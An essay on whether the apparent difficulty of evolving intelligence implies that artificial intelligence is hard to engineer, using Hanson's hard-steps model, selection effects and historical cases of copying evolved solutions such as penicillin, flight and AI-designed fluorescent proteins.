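# Copying an evolved solution as a way around a hard evolutionary search

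## What does it mean for intelligence to have been hard to evolve?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or planning. According to the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI), engineers have both, so they should be able to build a machine of human-level intelligence, meaning one that matches people in virtually every kind of thinking, perhaps before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines from the 1970s, and the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument compactly in 2010. The main objection is that nobody knows how lucky natural selection had to be. If intelligence arose on Earth through a run of luck that almost no other planet has had, its existence here is poor evidence that engineers can reproduce it. The philosophy paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this objection in detail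 and supplies much of the vocabulary for the debate.

One possible reply is that engineers need not repeat the search, because they have a template, an existing product of evolution that they can examine or record. Here the template is the human brain, together with what people have written and done. Whether this makes intelligence easy to engineer depends first on what "hard" means for a process that has no goal.

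### Natural selection as a search

Evolutionary search is natural selection seen as a process that tries variants and keeps those that reproduce better. Random mutation makes offspring differ slightly from their parents, the variants that leave more offspring become common, and further mutations then arise in those variants. The process has no goal, so "search" is a figure of speech for how variation and selection move a population through an enormous set of possible genomes.

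Evolutionary search works well when each small change brings an advantage, because a population can then arrive at a complicated organ through many small improvements. When a useful combination requires a series of changes that bring no advantage along the way, selection gives no direction, and the population has to wait for the right mutations to occur. The economist Robin Hanson was interested in steps of this second kind because they might explain why we see no aliens. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) describes a "trial and error" step as something like a search across a mostly flat fitness landscape, where failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. A fitness landscape is a map of how well each possible genome reproduces.

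A hard step is an evolutionary change of this sort whose expected waiting time, averaged over many imagined planets, is longer than the period in which the planet can support life. If a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and some necessary change has an expected waiting time of 100 billion years, the change will happen in time on about one such planet in nineteen. A hard step is therefore quite possible on any given planet, and nearly certain to occur somewhere if there are enough planets.

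### Five locks and one hour

Hanson uses locks as an illustration. A person has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten numbers each, and the expected times to open them range from 0.01 hours to 100 hours. Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. Suppose we hear only about the successes. The middle column below gives the expected times, and the right-hand column gives Hanson's averages for the successful attempts.

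| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as expected. The other three take nearly the same time as one another, although their difficulty differs by a factor of a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would have taken about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

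The reason is a short piece of mathematics. If a lock's expected time τ is much longer than the hour, the chance of opening it is practically the same in every minute of the hour. The chance of opening n such locks in order within a time T is then roughly

Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

The difficulties τ appear only as a constant that divides the whole expression, so they affect how often anyone succeeds but not when, among the successes, each lock opened. Those opening times behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T, which cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The time left over at the end therefore has about the same average as the time spent on each hard lock.

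The physicist Brandon Carter applied reasoning of this kind to the Earth in 1983. He argued that biology gives no reason for the expected time to evolve intelligent observers to be close to the lifetime of the Sun. If it were much shorter, observers should have appeared early in the planet's history. They appeared late, so it is probably much longer. On the dates that Shulman and Bostrom use, the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has somewhat more than a billion habitable years left, so we are about four fifths of the way through. By the formula above, the chance of finishing n hard steps grows as the n-th power of the time available. With seven hard steps, only about 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so this early, and with twenty steps only about 1% would. So the number of hard steps is probably small. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most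 one is likely to fall in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The timing gives almost no evidence about how hard each step was.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reject the premise that any step was improbable. They propose that humans came late because each stage had to wait until the Earth's surface was fit for it, though they do not claim to have falsified the older model. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that their model leaves the roughly even spacing of the great changes as a coincidence.

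### Why our own existence says so little

People who ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve see only a case where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two scenarios.

In the one they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, because there are many simple and easily discovered algorithms for intelligence. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gets there. (Hanson's figure for the stars in our past universe is a billion trillion, or 10²¹, so this scenario makes sense only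 in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.)

Whether intelligence evolves easily or on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Because this observation is certain under both hypotheses, it cannot favor one over the other. The simple evolutionary argument therefore fails when it concludes that intelligence cannot be very hard to evolve because it evolved here.

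Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrast intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. Because we would be here to notice whether or not they had it, its presence on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. Suppose we are unsure whether echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by 100.

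Some evidence about intelligence passes the same test, so the objection does not apply to it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on their own branches. Our existence did not require any of this, so it is evidence that the stretch from early nervous systems to a crow's brain is not exceedingly hard. It does not tell us how hard the first stage was, because all these animals inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, and that stage could have taken any amount of luck. It also does not show that the last stretch, from crow or ape to human, is easy, because no other surviving species has completed it. Perhaps that stretch is easy and our ancestors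 crowded out the competition, an explanation that Mills and colleagues also consider. An octopus brain may also work in a way that does not scale up.

How much this evidence shows depends on an unsettled question in probability. Some philosophers accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which says that your own existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist. Someone who starts out undecided between the two scenarios and applies this rule will conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as its rival, which outweighs any evidence from fossils. Shulman and Bostrom concede that it may seem objectionable to draw so strong an empirical conclusion from almost no data. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. The evolutionary record then has to be examined case by case,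 and they find that it is consistent with intelligence having been exceedingly hard to evolve, though not with many particular versions of that idea. I think it is safe to conclude only that nobody can now rule out that intelligence was very hard to evolve.

### From evolution's difficulty to the engineer's

Shulman and Bostrom call the general form of the evolutionary argument the argument from problem difficulty. In their numbering, though not in their words, it has four premises and a conclusion:

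- 1′. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
- 2′. If evolution did produce it, then the task is "non-hard" for a process of that kind.
- 3′. If the task is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine that matches us.
- 4′. If engineers face no extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed before too long.
- 5′. So a machine of human-level intelligence will come out of their work before long.

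They regard 1′ as well established and are willing to grant 4′. The selection effect strikes at 2′, which is the sentence about the lucky planet in more careful dress. (A sister argument has engineers rerun natural selection itself on fast computers. It needs 2′ as well, and runs up an enormous computing cost besides.)

Premise 3′ has had less attention, but it matters most here because it connects what evolution did to what engineers can do. The natural reason to expect people to solve a problem that blind variation solved is that they search more cleverly, since they have theories, make plans and can drop an approach that isn't working. Shulman and Bostrom note that this optimism needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and that with enough optimism the argument becomes superfluous, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even the problems that were extremely difficult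 for evolution.

If 2′ is false and intelligence really was hard to evolve, the argument from problem difficulty fails, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is hard to engineer. Premise 3′ covers only the case where the problem was easy for evolution. A pessimist needs a further premise, that whatever is hard for natural selection is also hard for engineers, and this is false as a general rule. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as capacities that are relatively hard for evolution to create and relatively easy for a modern civilization. These examples are limited evidence about intelligence, though, because fission came out of a well-developed physics of the nucleus, and it is much less clear that anyone has a comparable theory of intelligence.

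Intelligence also differs from fission in that evolution did produce it, so engineers can study the result, however long evolution took to find it. This raises the question of whether a step that was hard for evolution must also be hard for engineers.

### What evolution's search produced

The answer depends on what one thinks the evolutionary search found. A learning algorithm, a term from computing, is the rule by which a brain or program changes with experience, as distinct from what it has learned. A child who grows up in Lisbon learns Portuguese, but would have learned Japanese in Osaka by much the same rule. Natural selection produced that rule, along with whatever is built in at birth, but the child learned the language from other people.

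Engineers make the same distinction in their own systems. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, with adjustable connections between them. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training sets those weights. A procedure runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the output comes closer to what the engineers want. In reinforcement learning, the program tries something and receives a reward or a penalty instead of being compared with a correct answer, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In both cases, the training procedure and the network's layout correspond to the learning algorithm, and the finished weights hold what the network has learned.

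A brain's learning algorithm and the knowledge it acquires can be copied separately. An engineer might copy the algorithm and leave the system to learn everything for itself, or might put what people have learned into a system that learns in a quite different way. In Hard Intelligence, the rare thing is a workable algorithm. Evolution never searched for the knowledge people acquire with it, such as Portuguese.

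## Why might a solution that was hard to find be easy to copy?

Even if a workable learning algorithm evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, engineers do not need the same luck, because their own brains already run one. How much this helps them depends on what they can learn from the brain and how much work remains after that.

### Finding, reading and building

An inventor has to find a design that works and then build it. Someone who copies an existing example also has to build it, but reads the design off the example instead of finding it. If finding, reading and building take F, R and B units of effort, the inventor spends F + B and the copier spends R + B, so copying saves F − R. The copier's effort does not depend on F.

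Living cells depend on solutions being easier to copy than to find. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, pointed out that copying a cell takes the same amount of information as producing the first cell by evolution. The first cell may have taken hundreds of millions of years to appear, but a bacterium can make another in under an hour. Simon compared reproduction to solving a problem by remembering how a similar one was solved, which avoids most of the trial and error.

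### A lock with ten dials

A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations, only one of which opens it. At one try a second, a person who never repeats a combination needs about 159 years on average to open it. (Hanson's lock-pickers forget which combinations have failed, which would double the average.) The table shows how much work remains in several cases where somebody else has already opened a lock of the same make.

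| What the second person has | Work remaining | Average time at one try or reading a second |
|---|---|---|
| No open lock | up to 10¹⁰ tries | 159 years |
| An open lock with all ten dials visible | 10 readings | 10 seconds |
| An open lock with its dials covered | up to 10¹⁰ tries | 159 years |
| An open lock with six dials visible | 6 readings, up to 10⁴ tries | 83 minutes |
| No open lock, but each dial clicks when it is right | up to 100 tries | 55 seconds |
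| A visible open lock, but every lock has its own combination | up to 10¹⁰ tries | 159 years |

Someone who can see all ten dials of an opened lock can copy the combination with ten readings instead of searching through up to ten billion possibilities, however the first person found it. An eleventh dial would make the search ten times longer but add only one reading. So if a lock gives no clue until every dial is right, the harder it is to open the first time, the more a copier saves. Seeing only some of the dials also helps a lot, because each one the copier can read rules out nine tenths of the remaining combinations.

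The clicking lock is easy to open with or without an example, and copying saves at most ninety tries. Simon used a bigger lock, with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average to open it, and clicks reduce that to five hundred. He thought that stable intermediate forms, partly built structures that hold together on their own and can become parts of something larger, play the same role in evolution as the clicks. Where a chain of such forms leads to an organ, engineers without a template may be able to develop it by trial and error, as evolution did.

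### Knowing only that it can be done

The weakest kind of template shows an engineer only that a solution exists, like an open combination lock with its dials covered. The best-known comparison in this debate, between flight and machine intelligence, is of this kind because it doesn't depend on knowing how a wing works. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight before people mastered it, and that the existence of several intelligent animals should give us similar confidence about intelligent machines.

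Knowing that a lock can be opened is still useful. Suppose only 1% of locks of this make have a setting that opens them. Searching every setting of a dud takes 317 years, and there are on average 99 duds for every lock that opens, so one success takes about 31,500 years of work. If the lock is known to open, the average is 159 years. Knowing this saves no time for someone who was going to search this lock anyway, but it gives many people who would sensibly not have tried a reason to start.

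Evolved intelligence shows that intelligence is possible even if it arose by a fluke, so the selection effect doesn't undermine that conclusion. Moravec went further and wrote that designing something as good as a naturally evolved thing cannot be impossibly difficult. He reasoned that evolution and technology search under the same constraint. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of components in a design, unless small assemblies are built first and then combined into larger ones. Since evolution worked in such stages, he argued, engineers can too. This assumes that every stage was manageable. If partial progress brought no benefit at one stage, and life on Earth got through it by luck, then the existence of intelligent animals doesn't tell us how hard intelligence is to design.

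An existence proof alone also doesn't identify the missing ingredient. Moravec thought that AI mainly lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million, and he compared the AI programs of his day to aircraft with feeble engines. The files of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, contain notes on a version of this work, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The writer shared Moravec's general optimism but saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 might be enough if somebody programmed them well. Both men accepted that brains prove intelligence possible, but they disagreed about what AI lacked.

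### What more than possibility requires

To learn more from an example than that a solution is possible, engineers must be able to read it. Billions of working brains exist, but the parts that matter may be too small, too numerous or too fast to record. In that case R is large and could in principle exceed the effort of finding a design from scratch.

A copier must also either tell the essential parts from the incidental ones or be able to copy everything. Suppose the open lock has forty visible dials, of which only ten move the bolt. An engineer who can make a forty-dial lock can copy them all without knowing which ten matter. An engineer whose own lock has room for only ten must choose among about 848 million possible sets of ten, and at one try a second, finding the right set takes about thirteen years on average.

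Some features of the brain are easy to recognize as accidents of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although molecular evolution may have accounted for much of the selection that ever took place on Earth. They are less sure about the nerve cell. Computer models of single neurons predict their behavior impressively well but could still be wrong in some subtle way that matters. If so, an engineer who copied the wiring but simplified the cells would leave out the part evolution was lucky to find. The fact that every clever animal has neurons doesn't show they are necessary, because evolution may have had no way to reach the alternatives. The 1976 *Comments* object to any argument for neural networks based on animals having them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility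 of evolution."

Finally, the design has to work in the engineer's materials. Otherwise, even a perfect understanding of it is useless. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* attributes the fall of Icarus to unsuitable materials, and the real experimenters who later built flapping machines had little success either. A bird's muscles pull, while an engine turns a shaft. For intelligence, much depends on whether what matters about a brain is its computation, which a chip could also carry out, or some property of living tissue that a computer can imitate only with enormous computing power.

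### Luck and intricacy

The combination of the ten-dial lock is only ten digits long, and almost all the work of finding it goes into failed tries, which copying avoids. Copying helps less when a design is hard to produce because a great many parts have to be right. If a lock had a million dials and each clicked when set correctly, opening it would take no luck, but at one second per try and up to ten tries per dial, it could take 116 days. Reading the million digits off an open lock would still take nearly twelve days, and anyone who wanted their own lock would then have to make a million dials. Copying would save at most nine tenths of the search and none of the manufacturing.

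If Carter's reasoning from timing is sound, our history contains only a few hard steps, where natural selection had no partial progress to reward. Shulman and Bostrom infer that between those steps selection moved at roughly the speed we see in the record without any help from luck. On that view, the brain probably evolved through a handful of hard steps and an immense number of small improvements that selection could favor one at a time. Engineers who copy the right parts of the brain avoid having to search for the hard steps. But most of the brain's detail came from the small improvements, and engineers have to read that detail from the brain, work it out again for themselves, or manage without it.

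*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay on when very capable AI might arrive, argues that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that an intelligent machine must be intricate. Selection works under limits that engineers can escape. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and could hardly pass through the birth canal, so selection favored clever special-purpose parts in a small brain. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so selection favored instincts over learning. Engineers can buy more computers and collect more data. The brain would therefore look just as intricate even if a simple network, ten times its size and trained for ten times as long, could do the same work.

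That conclusion applies to intricacy in general, so a skeptic can still argue that machines need one particular feature of the brain and that engineers will not work it out soon. The essay's example is the ability to learn from little data. Running a company or leading an army offers few chances to practice, so a machine that needs far more examples than a person may never become good at it. If making the machine larger does not close the gap, engineers may have to search for the missing ingredient much as evolution did, over many generations of large populations. The essay calls this a good argument but does not accept it, because its factual claims were unverified and because a critic in 1895 could have said similar things about flight.

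I give the skeptic's side more weight than the essay does, because a simple design fails if it lacks even one essential feature. But the skeptic is right only if engineers also can't identify that feature by studying the brain, and the argument about data does not show this.

### Every observer has a template

The selection effect that hides how hard it was for intelligence to evolve also helps engineers. Any civilization that asks about this difficulty has a working example of its own kind of intelligence, even if evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By contrast, a civilization on a planet where no animal evolved sonar would have to invent it without an example, and the harder sonar is to evolve, the more civilizations are in that position.

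This weakens the pessimist's step from "hard for evolution" to "hard for engineers", though it does not rescue the simple evolutionary argument. However large the search effort F was, evolution has already done that work for every civilization that exists, so its engineers face only R + B, the work of reading the design and building a copy. But this guarantees only that a working design exists. Intelligent beings might be unable to read their own brains, or able to read them but unable to make the design work in anything except living cells. They also have no guaranteed example of anything more intelligent than themselves.

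Shulman and Bostrom do not make this point. They mention human brain emulation only in a footnote, as a possible exception to their view that machines are unlikely to match people evenly across every skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that restates their analysis, does not list copying as a way to salvage the evolutionary argument. People in online discussions have made a related argument, that the brain's origin may have been a fluke but its growth is not. Human embryos reliably grow brains without needing another fluke, and people can study how that happens.

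### What was built and how to build it

A template may show what was built without showing how to build it. Simon distinguished state descriptions, such as blueprints, from process descriptions, such as recipes. For a circle, "all the points at the same distance from a given point" is a state description, and "fix one arm of a compass and swing the other all the way round" is a process description. A complete map of an adult brain would be a blueprint. The objection to copying is that engineers might have such a map and still have no recipe. They would then need a second search, for a process, which could be as long as the one they avoided.

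Simon's account of problem-solving gives much of the answer. He thought that problem-solvers ordinarily look for the recipe for a given blueprint, and that the blueprint helps because it lets them recognize success. An engineer who can inspect the example in pieces can do better by checking each piece. If one component of the machine behaves like the matching component of the original, it is probably right, and the engineer can leave it alone and work on the next. The example therefore gives feedback on partial solutions, even if the original search had none.

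Sometimes the example includes its own recipe. When a DNA molecule copies itself, its two strands separate and each serves as the pattern for a new partner. As Simon observed, the genes as a whole are closer to a recipe for the organism than to a picture of it. Biologists can read that recipe, but it is written for cells, so the problem of materials comes back. For products that are purely information, there is almost no difference between a blueprint and a recipe. Anyone who has read the ten digits can dial them, and a description of a program that is complete enough for a computer to run needs no further building.

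The reply is weakest where the parts of the process interact. A baker who tries to copy a perfect loaf and gets a flat one knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the yeast, the oven or the resting time. If the dough rises only when all three are right, and each has ten possible settings, the baker may have to bake a thousand loaves. That is far fewer than ten billion, but the number grows tenfold with each additional factor that has to be right at the same time.

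## What happened when engineers copied other products of evolution?

Doctors, chemists and engineers copied many products of evolution long before anyone seriously tried to copy intelligence, so their record is a test of whether a working example spares people evolution's search. They differed mainly in how much of the original they kept. Some grew the organism itself, others borrowed a principle from it, and one recent group trained a computer model on billions of evolved examples.

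### Growing the original

In 1928 the London bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mold had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He named the active substance penicillin but could not purify enough of it to treat patients. A group at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on the problem in 1939. In February 1941 they treated a policeman with a severe infection, who improved for several days but died after the supply ran out. The main task after that was to produce more. American laboratories grew the mold in deep tanks, fed it a by-product of starch making and looked for more productive strains. One of the best came from a moldy cantaloupe in Peoria, Illinois. By the Normandy landings of June 1944 the Allies had enough penicillin for their wounded.

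The people who first made penicillin into a drug did not know its structure or how it worked. Chemists disagreed about the arrangement of its atoms until 1945, when Dorothy Hodgkin determined it with X-rays. Biochemists did not work out until the 1960s that penicillin kills bacteria by blocking an enzyme that strengthens their cell walls. During the war, hundreds of British and American chemists tried to make the molecule from simple chemicals, without the mold, but found no practical method. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology synthesized it in 1957, sixteen years after doctors treated a policeman with penicillin from the mold. His route was too inefficient to compete, and manufacturers still grow mold.

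Engineers have also increased the yield of the mold that makes penicillin. Factory scientists exposed it to X-rays and ultraviolet light, kept the mutants that yielded most, and repeated the process for decades, until their strains produced thousands of times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Like evolution, they used mutation and selection, but they started from a molecule that had already evolved, and they could measure every small gain in yield.

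Taq polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA, has a similar history. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Other researchers purified its DNA-copying enzyme in 1976. The enzyme became important after Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, invented the polymerase chain reaction in 1983. In each cycle of this reaction, heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. The number of copies doubles every cycle, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. But the heat destroyed the enzyme Mullis first used, so somebody had to add more in every cycle. His colleagues switched to Taq, which survives near-boiling water, and published the result in 1988.

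The engineers did not need to know why Taq survives heat, and researchers did not see its structure until 1995. Cetus put the gene for Taq into an ordinary laboratory bacterium, which made the same enzyme in quantity. Taq cannot correct its own copying errors, so laboratories that need more accuracy usually use enzymes from other heat-loving microbes.

Penicillin and Taq are the best cases for the argument, because the people who copied them skipped the search and needed to understand very little. They could do this because they kept the original's materials as well as its design, and living cells still made the product. The equivalent for intelligence is raising a child, which reliably reproduces human intelligence but does not put it in a machine.

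### Borrowing a principle from birds

Engineers could not grow a flying machine, and machines that flapped had little success. Around 1799 the English engineer George Cayley saw that a bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, and that a machine could use a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. A flying machine therefore did not have to copy every feature of a bird, just as opening the forty-dial lock does not require setting every dial.

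Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied birds' wings and measured the lift of flat and curved surfaces on a rotating arm. He found that a gently curved surface lifts much more than a flat one, and published the results in 1889 in a book whose title means *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. He made about two thousand glides and died after a crash in 1896. According to *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress exhibition, Wilbur Wright dated his interest in flight to Lilienthal's death.

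Lilienthal kept his balance by swinging his body, which was not enough in gusty air. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) begins the story of the Wrights' alternative with a letter Wilbur wrote in the spring of 1900 to Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider enthusiast. Wilbur thought that buzzards tilted by a gust recovered their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, one up and the other down. He had found a way to do the same with a machine by accident, while twisting an inner tube's cardboard box as he talked to a customer in the brothers' bicycle shop. Twisting, or "warping", the wings became their method of control. Their gliders still slipped sideways until they added a movable rudder, and the pilot could not work the warping and the rudder separately until 1905.

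The Wright brothers may not have learned this from birds. Orville said years later that he could think of nothing original they had learned by watching them. He compared it to "learning the secret of magic from a magician", because people who already know the trick notice things they missed before. Wilbur's letter is better evidence of what he saw, since he wrote it at the time, years before the brothers' patent suits made the origin of the idea a legal question. But both accounts may be right. By 1899 Wilbur had been reading Étienne-Jules Marey's description of how birds' wings move, and he may have noticed the buzzards' wing tips because he was already thinking about the problem of control.

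If Orville was right, an example is easiest to understand for someone who has already half solved the problem. In any case, building took longer than coming up with the idea. Chanute insisted that others had proposed twisting wings before the Wrights, but in his letter *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* he gave them "immense credit for devising apparatus" that made it work. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie, who tried to copy the Wright glider in 1904, feared that twisting would weaken the wings. He kept them rigid and added small moving surfaces that became known as ailerons, which airplanes still use and birds do not have.

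The Wrights also needed measurements that they could not easily get from birds. Their 1901 glider lifted much less than they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan, and tested about two hundred small wing shapes in it. Orville described the unpowered flights at Kitty Hawk as "laboratory work" for the powered machine, in a letter that the Shapell Manuscript Foundation presents as his own account of the invention. That machine flew in December 1903, but more than a year later the brothers still did not know how much power a bird uses. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, of January 1905, Wilbur discusses Cayley's attempt to work this out for a crow, doubts the result, and admits he has too little information to finish a similar calculation.

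The first powered flight came a century after Cayley's insight, even though people could watch birds the whole time. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay attributes the delay to engines. Before looking up any figures, its author guessed that powered flight would come soon after motors matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and then found that the Wright Flyer's motor had a similar ratio. On this view, birds are mainly useful as a benchmark for forecasting. The Wrights are very unlikely to have used them that way, given what Wilbur admitted in 1905.

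The first copy was far worse than the original. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out to measure gaps of this kind in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The group listed 32 candidate problems, from pumping blood to storing energy, to investigate how long engineers take to match evolution's best design and how similar their first equally good design is to it. It worked through flight in detail, and the table gives its middle estimates for five of the twelve flyers.

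| Flyer | Weight carried × distance, per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

By one measure of energy efficiency, the albatross is about fifty times as efficient as the Wright Flyer. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) found the albatross two to eight times as efficient as the 747, then the best machine. *Flights of wonder*, the post announcing the project's findings, summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won."

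In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a light solar-powered aircraft, to its comparison, and this one addition moved engineers from behind to ahead by a factor of about fifty. The comparison does not count the sunlight that the Zephyr gathers in flight or the energy that an albatross takes from the wind. On distance alone, the butterfly is still about two hundred times ahead. AI Impacts calls all this weak evidence because the set of examples is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for these measures. A 747, for example, also has to carry hundreds of passengers near the speed of sound.

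### Learning from millions of survivors

Evolution has left a far larger record of proteins than of wings. A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of twenty kinds, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it does. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), which comes from a jellyfish, folds into a barrel. A few amino acids at the center then react with one another to form a structure that absorbs blue light and emits green light. Biologists attach GFP to other proteins to make parts of a cell glow.

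Engineers have long modified green fluorescent protein (GFP). According to Owl Posting's *A primer on GFP and esmGFP*, the typical engineered variant changes 5 to 15 of the protein's 238 amino acids. Engineers stayed close to the original because most larger changes stop the protein from glowing.

The company EvolutionaryScale went much further with ESM3, a language model for proteins. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* explains how the company adapted the method. For each protein, engineers wrote its amino acid sequence, folded shape and known functions as three strings of symbols. They hid some of the symbols and adjusted the network's weights to predict them better. They repeated this across billions of proteins from soil, oceans, hot vents and elsewhere. Laboratories have measured the shapes of relatively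 few of these, so the engineers added hundreds of millions of computer-predicted shapes and functions. The model has 98 billion weights, and training took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

The proteins in an evolutionary record are the ones that worked well enough to survive. The model learned from related proteins which amino acids tend to occur together, without being shown how the proteins work.

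To make a new green fluorescent protein (GFP), the researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the core of the natural protein and had it fill in the rest. They made 96 of the designs in the laboratory, and several glowed. One of these was unlike any protein in nature, but it was fifty times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to start glowing properly, compared with less than a day for natural ones. The researchers had the model continue from that dim protein and made another 96 designs. Several were about as bright as natural GFPs, and they named the brightest esmGFP. The paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, appeared in *Science* in January 2025.

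esmGFP differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 positions, so the two are 58% identical. ScienceAlert names the neighbor as tagRFP, a red protein that biologists developed from one in a sea anemone. There are about 10²⁹⁸ possible chains of 229 amino acids, and the researchers found a good one in 192 laboratory tests.

The 500 million years in the paper's title comes from a comparison with nature. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ this much have usually been evolving apart for hundreds of millions of years, and EvolutionaryScale estimated from their rate of change how long esmGFP would have taken to evolve. I don't think this measures how much searching the model saved. Two lineages of a protein drift apart over time even when both keep working equally well, so the figure is a difference in sequence expressed in years. The researchers also supplied the part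 that makes light, so ESM3 did not discover fluorescence, and it is unclear whether a model trained on data with no fluorescent proteins could have done so.

### A copy that has not worked

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it directly because the bond between the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule is very strong. Some bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to split the molecule and make ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. Crystallographers published the structure of the enzyme's main component in 1992, including the cluster of iron, sulfur and molybdenum atoms where the reaction happens. They did not detect the atom at the center of the cluster until 2002, and chemists identified it as carbon in 2011.

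Chemists have since made compounds that turn nitrogen into ammonia in a flask under mild conditions. These compounds tend to wear out quickly or need expensive ingredients, and none has replaced the industrial method. The enzyme's structure shows where the atoms sit, but not how electrons and hydrogen reach the nitrogen in the right order. Moving the enzyme's genes into other organisms has worked better, up to a point. Biologists moved them from one species of bacterium into another in the early 1970s, twenty years before they had the structure, but they have not yet produced a wheat or maize plant that fixes its own nitrogen. Oxygen destroys the enzyme, and a cell needs a set of other proteins to assemble it.

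Farmers do not depend on this copy, because engineers had already found another way to make ammonia. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a process, in industrial use since 1913, that combines nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at more than 400 °C and around two hundred times atmospheric pressure.

### How often the two use the same principle

The contrast between the enzyme and the factory may be typical. Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, found only 12% similarity between the principles that biology and technology use to solve problems. They concluded that technology mostly solves problems by changing how it uses energy, while biology relies on information and structure.

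The group used TRIZ, a Russian system for inventors based on the study of many patents. TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict, in which improving one thing makes another worse, and offers forty principles for resolving conflicts, such as dividing an object into parts or doing some of the work in advance. *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, 2009) describes how the group compared engineering with biology. They sorted all conflicts by six fields (substance, structure, energy, information, space and time) into a table of 36 cells, each listing the principles that engineers use for one kind of conflict. They then filled a second table from about 2,500 conflicts in 500 biological phenomena. The similarity between the two tables was 0.12, where 1 means they are identical. A simple count gives nearly the same result, since 33 of the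 roughly 300 entries in the two tables appear in the same cell of both. In 14 cells, the tables have no principles in common.

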